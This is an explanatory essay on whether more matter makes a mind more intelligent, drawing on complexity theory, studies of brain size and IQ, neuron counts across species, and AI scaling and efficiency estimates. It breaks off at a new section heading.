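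People can hold hour-long conversations using brains that weigh 1.4 kilograms, so they must use something far more compact than a lookup table. A compact program needs less matter because it computes answers instead of storing them all. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of numbers of up to 20 digits would have 10^40 entries, each about 133 bits long. At one bit per atom, it would have a mass of 1.3 × 10^17 kilograms, roughly 12 times that of Mars's moon Phobos. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 products of single digits, some rules for carrying, and about 400 small multiplications. The method is short because all 10^40 products follow from the same few rules.

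Storing an answer can still be better than working it out again, especially if the machine needs it often. Xu and Li (2025), in *Information Physics of Intelligence*, claim to have found the threshold at which computing an answer takes less energy than retrieving it. The general idea is plausible, but their derivation assumes that recording a bit gives off as much heat as erasing one. That isn't true of slow copying into blank memory, so their threshold is not a physical law.

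### Trading memory for time

A machine can also save working memory by recomputing intermediate results when it needs them instead of storing them. A Turing machine that runs for t steps can use at most about t cells of tape. In the 1970s John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that about t/log t cells are enough. Nobody made a comparable improvement for 50 years, until Ryan Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that a machine can get the same yes-or-no answer with about √(t log t) cells.

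If a program runs for t = 10^20 steps, log₂ t is about 66 and the square root of t log t is about 8 × 10^10. Ignoring constant factors and storing one bit in each cell, the program needs about 10 gigabytes of working memory. The older method needs about 1.5 × 10^18 cells, or 190,000 terabytes, and a cell for every step would take 12.5 million terabytes.

Williams divides a run of t steps into blocks of b steps. The machine moves at most one cell along a tape at each step, so during a block it touches only a few stretches of tape, each about b cells long. To compute what a block writes, the simulation needs only what a few earlier blocks left on those stretches. Those blocks depend in turn on a few earlier ones, which forms a tree with the last block at its root and up to about t/b levels.

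The obvious way to work through this tree saves nothing, because it stores about b bits at each of t/b levels, or t bits in total. Williams instead uses an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. It turns the work of each block into a polynomial and recovers the block's result from the polynomial's values at several points. It can use the same b bits of workspace at every level of the tree, and needs only about log b further bits for each level. The total is about

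b + (t/b) · log b

Shorter blocks need less workspace but make the tree taller. The total is smallest when the two terms are about equal, which happens when b is about √(t log t).

Saving memory this way takes a huge amount of time. For a block of b steps, evaluating the polynomial at a single point takes roughly 2^b steps, a number with about 24 billion digits when b is 8 × 10^10. The original program would finish in about three years at a trillion steps a second, but no machine in the universe could complete even one step of Williams's tree. The simulation takes roughly as long as a machine with that much memory can run without repeating a state. Williams leaves open whether some other method could save memory without taking so much time.

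The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary computers, which can fetch data from anywhere in memory at any step. A block of such a program can depend on very many earlier blocks, so the description of the tree becomes too big to store. Williams can extend the result to these machines only when the parts of memory the program will use are easy to calculate in advance. He also extends it to Turing machines with multidimensional tapes, but this saves less memory. With three-dimensional tapes, which are closer to physical memory, a program of 10^20 steps needs about 2 × 10^16 cells.

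The theorem therefore gives no way to build a practical small mind, but it does show that memory is hard to replace. Williams deduces from it that some problems a Turing machine can solve with n cells of memory take nearly n² steps, whatever program it runs. On these problems, a mind with a billion cells that could take only a few billion steps would run out of time long before it made full use of its memory.

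### How long a general predictor's program must be

Williams's method saves working memory but doesn't shorten the program. Shane Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a sufficiently general predictor needs a long program. This matters for intelligence because, to achieve its goals, a mind has to predict the effects of its actions.

Legg considers endless sequences of bits that a program could generate. He measures each sequence by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that sees the sequence so far and guesses the next bit, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

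A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, even if the first trillion bits have no pattern. But every predictor also has a sequence that it never gets right. To generate it, a program runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess. This program contains only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Guessing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because the program can output whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess.

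A program only slightly longer than n bits is also enough. Legg's example runs every program of up to n bits side by side and predicts with one whose output matches the sequence so far. To determine which programs to wait for, it must include a count of those that continue for ever, and that count takes about n bits to write down. Nobody could use this predictor, since for n = 100 it would have to run about 2.5 × 10^30 programs at once.

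A mind therefore needs more bits to become a fully general predictor of more complex sequences, and it needs matter to store them, but not much. Present-day memory cards can store a terabyte in about a quarter of a gram, so cards holding the data in Izhikevich's simulation would weigh only 2.5 kilograms. A neural network stores its knowledge less densely, at a few bits per parameter. Legg's theorem sets a minimum only for the size of the program, and a predictor may need much more memory while it runs.

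The theorem also describes a harder task than any real mind faces. A mind has to predict the sequences its surroundings produce, not every sequence up to some complexity. If its surroundings follow simple rules, a short program may be enough. But Legg also proves that, for any n, there is a single sequence of complexity about n that only predictors of about that complexity can learn. Such a predictor must start with information it couldn't learn by watching the sequence. More computing power would not replace that information, because Legg already assumes unlimited computing power.

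### Where more hardware hardly helps

Extra matter helps least when the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a mind has to find a secret key of n bits and can only try the keys one by one. There are 2^n keys, so doubling the hardware lets it search for a key just one bit longer in the same time.

Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter can perform 10^40 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^47 a year. If it could test a key with each operation, it could try every 157-bit key in a year. The ordinary matter in the observable universe has a mass of about 10^53 kilograms, or about 2^176. Using all of it would lengthen the searchable key by only 176 bits, to 333, even if signals between distant parts took no time.

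A small machine with a better program can outperform a far larger one. If all the ordinary matter in the universe tried every order of the van's stops, at one operation per order, it could find the shortest route for 70 stops in a year. A single kilogram running the program that builds a table could find the shortest route for 71 stops in far less than a second. At 50 bits per entry, the table for 71 stops would nearly fill the kilogram's memory.

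Forecasting has similar diminishing returns when the system is chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. Suppose an error starts at size e and doubles every τ days. It reaches the largest tolerable size, E, after

T = τ · log₂(E/e)

days. Halving the initial error therefore extends the forecast by τ days, however accurate it already was. If τ is two days, a forecast with a thousandth of the initial error lasts about 20 days longer.

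Halving the error in a computer model of the weather might mean using grid cells half as wide in all three dimensions and time steps half as long, which takes 16 times as much computation. Enlarging the computer from one kilogram to all the ordinary matter in the observable universe would allow 44 such halvings and extend the forecast by 88 days. This would also require measurements of the present weather about 18 trillion times as precise, which a larger computer can't provide.

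### A logic problem too large for the universe

Someone might still find a better program for key searches or route planning. Stockmeyer and Meyer ruled this out for another problem in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*. They first proved their result in 1974 and published it in a journal in 2002.

The problem is to decide whether sentences about whole numbers and finite sets of them, written in a certain logical language, are true. One such sentence is "every finite set of numbers that isn't empty has a largest member". Methods for deciding them have existed since around 1960, but Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit able to decide every sentence of up to 610 symbols must have more than 10^125 logic gates. They estimated that the known universe could hold at most 10^125 protons, even if they filled it completely. The blog post *P=NP* (2017) points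 out that sentences of this length almost fit into two tweets.

Their proof starts with a counting argument. A circuit with 430 input bits and one output bit computes a rule that assigns yes or no to each input. There are far more such rules than circuits with 10^125 gates or fewer, so some rules need a larger circuit. A few hundred symbols of the logical language are enough to define one of these rules, as the first in a fixed order that no small circuit can compute. A sentence of 610 symbols can then state that this rule assigns yes to a particular input. A circuit that could decide all such sentences could also compute the rule, so it can't be small.

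The result applies to small machines that run for a long time as well as to large circuits. A short program that takes T steps can become a circuit of roughly T log T gates, so, ignoring constants, such a program would need about 10^122 steps to decide the hardest of these sentences. At Lloyd's rate for atoms, all the ordinary matter in the observable universe would take about 10^22 years to perform that many steps. Universality still holds, since a small machine with enough memory could eventually decide every sentence, but no machine of any size could do so in a reasonable time.

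Allowing a machine to make some mistakes doesn't help much. Stockmeyer and Meyer show that a circuit that uses random bits and is right at least two-thirds of the time on every sentence still needs more than 10^125 gates for sentences of up to 614 symbols. They have no comparable figure for quantum circuits.

The proof does not settle how many of the sentences are hard. Adding a table of correct answers would fix a circuit that fails on only a few. Stockmeyer and Meyer calculate that a circuit with fewer than 10^124 gates must be wrong about more than 10^121 sentences. But there are nearly 10^1,098 strings of 610 symbols, so these may be a negligible fraction of all sentences. A small mind might correctly decide almost every sentence that anyone would want to ask about.

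### Shortcuts and the P versus NP question

Nobody has a proof like Stockmeyer and Meyer's for route planning, and clever methods often do much better than exhaustive search. By 2006 the mathematician William Cook and his colleagues had found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Their methods ruled out huge numbers of tours at once, but they are not guaranteed to be fast for every set of points.

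In the P versus NP problem, a method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the set for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. For example, checking that a given route is shorter than 100 kilometres is easy, even if finding such a route is hard. The open question is whether the two sets are the same. If they are, every problem in NP has a fast method, and a small computer might find routes that the whole universe couldn't find by trying every possible route. However, a fast method in this sense can still be too slow to use if the exponent is very large.

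Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE, a class that includes all of NP and every other yes-or-no problem that a machine can solve with a modest amount of memory. Williams describes his theorem as a little progress towards such a proof. Stockmeyer and Meyer noted in 2002 that, for unrestricted circuits, the best known lower bounds for problems in NP were only about three gates per bit of input, which is far too weak to show that route planning needs a large machine. A mind that fails at a large problem of this kind may lack a short program that would solve it, or the problem may be one that no mind of any size could solve in time.

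## What brains show about size and intelligence

Animals rarely face problems as hard as deciding 610-symbol sentences in logic, so extra matter might help them a great deal. We can check by comparing brains, which range from about a milligram in a honeybee to about eight kilograms in a sperm whale. Even healthy people's brains can differ by several hundred grams.

### Brain size and test scores in people

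An IQ score combines a person's results on several mental tests. The average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. IQ covers only part of intelligence, but researchers have both IQ scores and brain scans for many thousands of people.

The first magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) study of brain volume and IQ, in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 among college students, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Later studies were larger and mostly found weaker correlations. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig et al., 2015) pooled results from more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann et al., 2022) extended the data to 26,764 people and again found 0.24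 in healthy samples.

The estimated correlation between brain size and intelligence depends partly on which studies analysts include and how they correct the results. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates arrived at 0.40 in 2017. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 reasonable combinations of such choices and got results from 0.10 to 0.37, with three quarters no higher than 0.26. They also found signs that researchers report large correlations more readily than small ones, so they treat their own estimate of 0.24 as an upper limit. However, weak intelligence tests can make the correlation look smaller than it is. It was 0.31 in studies with the best tests and 0.19 in those with middling ones, so the true value could still be slightly above 0.24.

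With a correlation of 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in IQ, since that share is the square of the correlation. Among people with brains of the same size, the standard deviation of IQ would be about 14.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. If both measures follow bell curves, the larger-brained of two people chosen at random has the higher IQ about 58 per cent of the time.

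In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019), Nave, Jung and colleagues avoided selective reporting by publishing their analysis plan in advance and using a single large sample. They studied 13,608 adults over 40 from the UK Biobank, a British health database. Each had an MRI scan and took a two-minute, 13-question reasoning test at least once. After controlling for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry, the team found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and test score. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 IQ points.

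Brain volume explained about 2 per cent of the variance in scores beyond what the controls explained. That is less than 0.19 squared, or 3.6 per cent, because sex and height also predict brain volume. The test is short, so its scores are noisy. When Nave and colleagues corrected for this, the correlation rose to as much as 0.25. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a similar figure, 0.276, for 18,426 Biobank participants. The volunteers were better off than the average Briton and almost all of European descent, so the result may not apply to everyone.

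A larger brain does not always come with higher intelligence. Men's brains are substantially larger than women's on average, yet men and women differ very little or not at all in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections compensate for the difference in size. People with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain, typically score below average on IQ tests, according to the University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs*.

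### Evidence about cause

A correlation between brain size and IQ could arise without either affecting the other. Wealthier families might give their children better food, which enlarges the children's brains, and better schools, which raise their scores. Clever people might also tend to marry people with large heads, so that their children inherit both traits.

*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) tested these explanations by comparing siblings. Among 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study, the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher. The within-family correlation was 0.18 after correction for measurement error. It was 0.19 in a second sample of 2,698 people in Minnesota, where the researchers measured head circumference instead of scanning brains. Earlier studies of fewer than 100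 people had found no such tendency, but they were too small to reliably detect a correlation of this size.

Siblings grow up with the same parents and usually in the same home, so differences between families can't explain the result. Marriage patterns can't explain it either, because chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child inherits. But one sibling may have had a serious illness that reduced both brain growth and test scores, or years of mental activity may have changed the brain. If the entire 0.18 association were causal, a brain one standard deviation larger would raise IQ by about 2.7 points.

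Genetic data can help show the direction of cause. If a larger brain raises intelligence, gene variants that enlarge the brain should also raise test scores. But variants that raise test scores need not enlarge the brain, since a variant might improve the connections between neurons without adding volume. Lee and Morris (2025) describe a comparison that fits this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected volume and IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 most strongly linked to IQ did.

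The pattern weakened when larger studies added more variants. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* also found genetic evidence for an effect in the other direction, with each standard deviation of childhood cognitive ability adding 0.40 standard deviations to the volume inside the skull. Both methods can mislead if the same genes affect size and ability separately. This is a serious possibility, because *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* found 92 genes shared by the two traits, mostly in pathways that regulate cell growth.

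Lee and Morris think that the link between brain volume and intelligence is probably causal but that volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. The sibling evidence makes a small causal effect likely.

### Counting neurons instead of grams

Until 2005, most estimates of the number of neurons in a brain were little better than guesses. The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent then found a way to count them by dissolving a brain into a liquid. The cells break up but their nuclei survive, so researchers can stain the neurons' nuclei, count those in a small sample and calculate the total for the whole brain. The table gives approximate counts, all from this method except the honeybee's. The third column of figures covers the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of a mammal's brain, or, in birds, the pallium, which does similar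 work.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 milligram | just under 1 million | none |
| Raven | 14 grams | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 grams | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Capybara | 76 grams | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 grams | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kilograms | 86 billion | 16 billion |
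| African elephant | 4.6 kilograms | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Brain mass is a poor guide to the number of neurons because neurons differ in size. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons has about 35 times the mass. In primates, neurons stay nearly the same size, so a brain with ten times as many has only about 11 times the mass. A macaque therefore has four times as many neurons as a capybara in a brain of similar mass. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent would need a 35-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a person.

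In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, counted neurons in 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many per gram of brain as primates with brains of the same mass. The macaw in the table has slightly more neurons in its pallium than the macaque has in its cortex, though its brain weighs only a quarter as much.

This helps explain some of what animals can do. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals of 36 species for self-control. In one task, animals learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and the animals had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Species with larger brains generally did better. But when Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave ravens the tube task in 2016, the birds made no mistakes and equalled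 the great apes, whose brains are more than 20 times as heavy.

Neuron number explains the ravens' success better than mass does, but not completely. A chimpanzee's cortex has an estimated total of around 6 or 7 billion neurons, several times the raven's 1.2 billion. The task may also be so easy that it can't distinguish between the best performers. In 2020, Simone Pika and colleagues used a broader set of tests and found that young ravens matched chimpanzees and orangutans on most of them, though not on the spatial ones. They tested only eight ravens, all raised by hand.

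An elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a person's, but about 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Herculano-Houzel therefore argues that the number of neurons in the cortex matters most for intelligence, and people have far more of these than elephants do. This fits the usual ranking of people above elephants, but the cerebellum also contributes to thought, and leaving it out is less convincing when the main reason is that the total would put elephants first.

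Humans may not even have the most cortical neurons. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as people have. They counted cells in thin slices under a microscope. Herculano-Houzel doubts the figure because she expected far fewer from the way neuron numbers scale in related mammals. If the estimate is right, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has shown, or the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to intelligence across such different animals.

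Insects make the weakness of both measures clearer. Honeybees can learn the rule "choose the one that matches" with smells and then apply it to colours. They can also distinguish small numbers of objects. Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009) that much of a large brain repeats the same circuits, which gives an animal sharper vision or finer control of a large body without necessarily giving it new kinds of ability.

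Bees may manage this by using time in place of neurons. A bee inspecting a pattern flies past the items one by one instead of taking in the whole scene at once. Vera Vasas and Chittka (2019) simulated this and found that a network of four artificial neurons could compare numbers of items. Their result shows that an efficient way of inspecting a scene can replace many neurons, but a real bee may need more than four, since the network handled only this one task and received its input in a convenient form.

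A neuron count doesn't show what the neurons do. A human neuron typically has thousands of connections, and most learning changes those connections without adding cells. An adult who learns to read gains few neurons, if any. Two brains can also have the same number of neurons even if one contains a thousand copies of a single circuit and the other contains a thousand different circuits.

### Living with half a cortex

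Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy by removing or disconnecting one hemisphere of the brain, an operation called a hemispherectomy. If ability were proportional to the amount of cortex, these patients would lose about half their ability.

Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had undergone the operation between the ages of three months and 11 years. All six had good language skills and coped well with everyday life. The team mapped seven networks of brain regions whose activity normally rises and falls together, such as those for vision and attention, and compared them with the same networks in a large group of people with two hemispheres. The patients had all seven networks. Connections within each network were about as strong as usual, but connections between networks were stronger.

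A patient's single hemisphere, if it is typical, has about 8 billion cortical neurons, roughly as many as a chimpanzee's whole cortex. Yet these patients can talk, unlike chimpanzees, which is one of the clearest signs that organisation matters as well as the number of neurons.

After the operation, patients still usually lose sight in half of the visual field and have a weak hand and limited finger control on the side opposite the missing hemisphere. Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested 40 patients on recognising words and faces. The patients averaged more than 80 per cent correct whichever hemisphere they had kept, but did worse than people with both hemispheres.

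These patients can't show what a healthy person would lose if half the cortex were removed. Their epilepsy had often damaged the hemisphere that surgeons removed, and seizures starting there could disrupt the other one. In a study of 71 children by Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues (2004), 53 had IQ scores from before and after surgery. The scores of 34 changed by less than 15 points, but many of the children had scored low to begin with. Kliemann's six patients had unusually good outcomes. Most patients also have the operation young, when the remaining hemisphere can still take over much of the other's work. An adult who loses the left hemisphere to a stroke usually has severe trouble speaking.

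### Claims of minds with almost no brain

"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", a 1980 article by Roger Lewin in *Science*, described a student at Sheffield University with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. He had hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid inside the brain, and his doctor, John Lorber, claimed that he had "virtually no brain". Lorber estimated that the layer of tissue inside the student's skull was about a millimetre thick, instead of the normal several centimetres.

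Lorber relied on early CT scans, which other specialists said were hard to interpret. Small errors in the layer's thickness greatly change its estimated volume because it covers such a large area. In a spherical skull with an inner radius of 7 centimetres, a layer one millimetre thick has a volume of about 60 cubic centimetres. A layer one centimetre thick has a volume of about 530 cubic centimetres, more than a third of a normal brain. Lorber never published the detailed measurements that other researchers needed to check his claim.

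In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a later case with better scans, a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, whose skull was mostly full of fluid. His IQ was 75, lower than about 95 per cent of people's, so his mind was at least somewhat affected. The fluid had probably built up over many years, which can stretch and compress tissue without destroying all of it. Nobody counted his neurons, so we don't know how many he had lost. Both cases suggest that a brain can work when badly distorted, but neither shows that a mind can do without most of its neurons.

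### Why brains can't simply grow

Wiring is one reason evolution hasn't given people far larger brains, even if more neurons help a little. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, and in axons with an insulating sheath, signal speed is roughly proportional to the fibre's thickness.

Suppose a brain becomes k times as wide in every direction. An axon that crosses it must be k times as long. To deliver its signal in the same time, it must also be k times as fast and therefore k times as thick. The volume of an axon is proportional to its length times the square of its thickness, so each one takes up

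k × k² = k³

times as much space. The volume of the brain has also grown by k³, so there is room for no more long axons than before. Doubling the brain's width would take eight times the matter without adding a single long-distance connection. If the axons kept their original thickness, four times as many would fit, but their signals would take twice as long.

Real brains compromise by keeping most connections short. Even so, Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski (2000) found that white matter, which consists mainly of long axons, grows faster than grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies. In mammals from shrews to elephants, white matter volume increases as the 1.23 power of grey matter volume, so a brain with twice as much grey matter tends to have about 2.3 times as much white matter.

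Signal delays also grow as brains get larger. James Ringo and colleagues (1994) estimated that a signal takes 25 milliseconds or more to travel between the human hemispheres along an axon of ordinary thickness. They suggested that fast tasks such as speech therefore work better within one hemisphere, and that this is why the two sides of the brain specialise. They called this a conjecture. It would explain why a larger brain might divide into separate specialised parts before it became better at thinking as a whole.

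Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but noise limits how thin an axon can be, as Douglas Fox described in *The Limits of Intelligence* (*Scientific American*, 2011). An axon fires when tiny pores in its membrane, called ion channels, open and let charged atoms through. The channels sometimes open by accident. In a thick axon this makes no difference, but in one less than about a tenth of a micrometre across, a few accidental openings can set off a false signal.

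A larger brain also needs more food. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) estimated that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, or about 520 for a human brain. They calculated that a primate with a human's body and brain would need more than nine hours a day to eat enough if it lived on raw food, as other apes do. They argue that cooking removed this limit for our ancestors. Almost all the energy ends up as heat, which the blood must carry away, so a larger brain must give more of its space to blood vessels. Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis.

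Researchers disagree about how close the human brain is to the limit. Peter Cochrane and colleagues at British Telecom's laboratories concluded in 1995, from a simple model of neurons and their connections, that it is within 10 to 20 per cent of the maximum for its design. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman estimated that processing power would rise until the brain reached about 3,500 cubic centimetres, more than twice its present size, and then fall as wiring took up more of the space. The difference suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the models' assumptions. Both also start from the human design. Birds' neurons are packed more densely, but nobody knows whether that packing would work in a brain as large as ours.

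Several of these limits apply only to brains. A computer doesn't have to be born or live on raw food, and its wires can be narrower than the thinnest reliable axon. Its signals can also travel at close to the speed of light, about three million times as fast as in the fastest axons, without needing thicker wires. Delay, heat and the space taken up by wiring affect any mind, whatever it is made of, but they become serious at different sizes. For a mind running at human speed, the delay limit is 30,000 kilometres across if signals travel at the speed of light, but about 10 metres if they travel at 100 metres a second.

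## What AI systems show about size and ability

Researchers can test directly how size affects ability in artificial neural networks. They can train two networks, one ten times as large as the other, on the same text by the same method, and then give both the same tests. Nobody can enlarge a person's brain to see whether the person becomes more intelligent, so the evidence about brain size comes from people and species that also differ in other ways.

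A network's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. Each usually takes two bytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about two terabytes. Developers measure training by its compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. More compute doesn't always require more matter, because a thousand chips running for ten days can do as much as ten thousand running for one day.

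### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes. They found that a model's error in predicting the next piece of text fell smoothly as a power of its parameters, its training text and its compute. For compute, the exponent was about 0.05:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Cutting the error by a tenth therefore takes about eight times as much compute.

Kaplan's team advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. Later researchers traced this advice to mistakes such as relying on very small models, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion. The two models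 took about the same compute to train, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text.

Test scores also rise slowly with compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many subjects. After adjusting for each model's release date and developer, they found that ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. At that rate, going from 50 to 60 per cent correct would take about 3.3 times as much compute, going from 80 to 90 per cent would take about 11 times as much, and going from 90 to 99 per cent would take about 1,100 times as much.

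These figures describe what happens when developers add compute and change nothing else. In practice they also improve their methods and data.

### The same ability in fewer parameters

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how much ability developers get from each parameter. They trained a series of small reference models and used them to estimate how large a model built the same way would need to be to reach a given score. A model's "capability density" is the estimated size of the reference model that would match its score, divided by its own size. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

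"Densing Law of LLMs" reports the density of 29 open models, based on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. The first Llama model, which Meta released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months, or about twelvefold a year. MiniCPM, released four months after Mistral 7B, matched its performance with about a third of the parameters.

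Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise to more and better training text. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took about 7.2 × 10^23. The newer model scores slightly higher on MMLU, an older version of the same exam. It needs an eighth of the memory to run, but Meta used about 30 per cent more compute to train it.

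Developers can also shrink a finished model by removing parts of it (pruning) or by training a smaller model to imitate its outputs (distillation). The smaller model isn't necessarily more efficient. All but one of the compressed models that Xiao and colleagues examined had a lower density than the original, perhaps because their developers hadn't trained them for long enough.

The doubling time is probably too short as a measure of general ability. Some developers train their models on questions like those in the tests, which inflates the scores of newer models. The measure also does not count the computation a model does before it answers.

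### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a better model than GPT-4.5, released that February, but it very likely took less compute to train. This estimate comes from *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI doesn't publish the actual figures.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its highest setting. They estimate that ability rises by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the increase in compute if the method stays the same. With its old methods, OpenAI would therefore have needed about

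e^((2.65 − 2.09)/0.168) ≈ 28

times as much compute to make the same improvement. This is a rough figure, because the 0.168 comes from Meta's Llama models, not OpenAI's.

Epoch AI attributes the saving to post-training. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text (pre-training) and then train it in particular skills (post-training). Most used to devote about 100 times as much compute to pre-training as to post-training. In late 2024 they found better ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training, with post-training unchanged.

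Some of the computation saved is used elsewhere. A reasoning model writes much more text for each question, so it needs more computation to answer it. OpenAI probably also used more total compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected OpenAI to use more compute for GPT-6, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of the budget.

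### How fast software improves

Better methods and data have much the same effect as more hardware. Researchers therefore use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likens a set of chips running improved algorithms to a larger set running the old ones.

Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency vary widely. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the pre-training compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. For image recognition, the halving time was 9 months. Mertens and colleagues estimate that advances shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, which is a factor of about 3.5 per year.

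Ho and colleagues separated the effect of software from that of hardware in two steps. They first compared models within three Llama families, whose members differ in size but share a training method, to measure how much ability compute adds on its own. They then subtracted this contribution from the scores of the leading models. The remainder rose by about 0.3 points a year, which means that the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year. The estimate varies by family, with a fourfold fall for Llama 2 and a twentyfold fall for Llama 3.1.

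*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, used a simpler method. For each of several levels of ability, it listed the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

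| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same ability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared advances only | 3.5-fold | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The MIRI method is sensitive to single models, and its rates for different levels ran from twofold to 30,000-fold. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later Anthropic released a model in the same range that probably used much less compute, but the difference did not come from a tenfold discovery made that week. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also gives results without Grok 3 and another large model. The average fell only to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16. Taking other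 evidence into account, the paper estimates 20-fold, and the range in the table is for that estimate.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. It attributes most of the gain to better data rather than better algorithms. Much of that data is synthetic, meaning written by other AI models.

### Help from larger models

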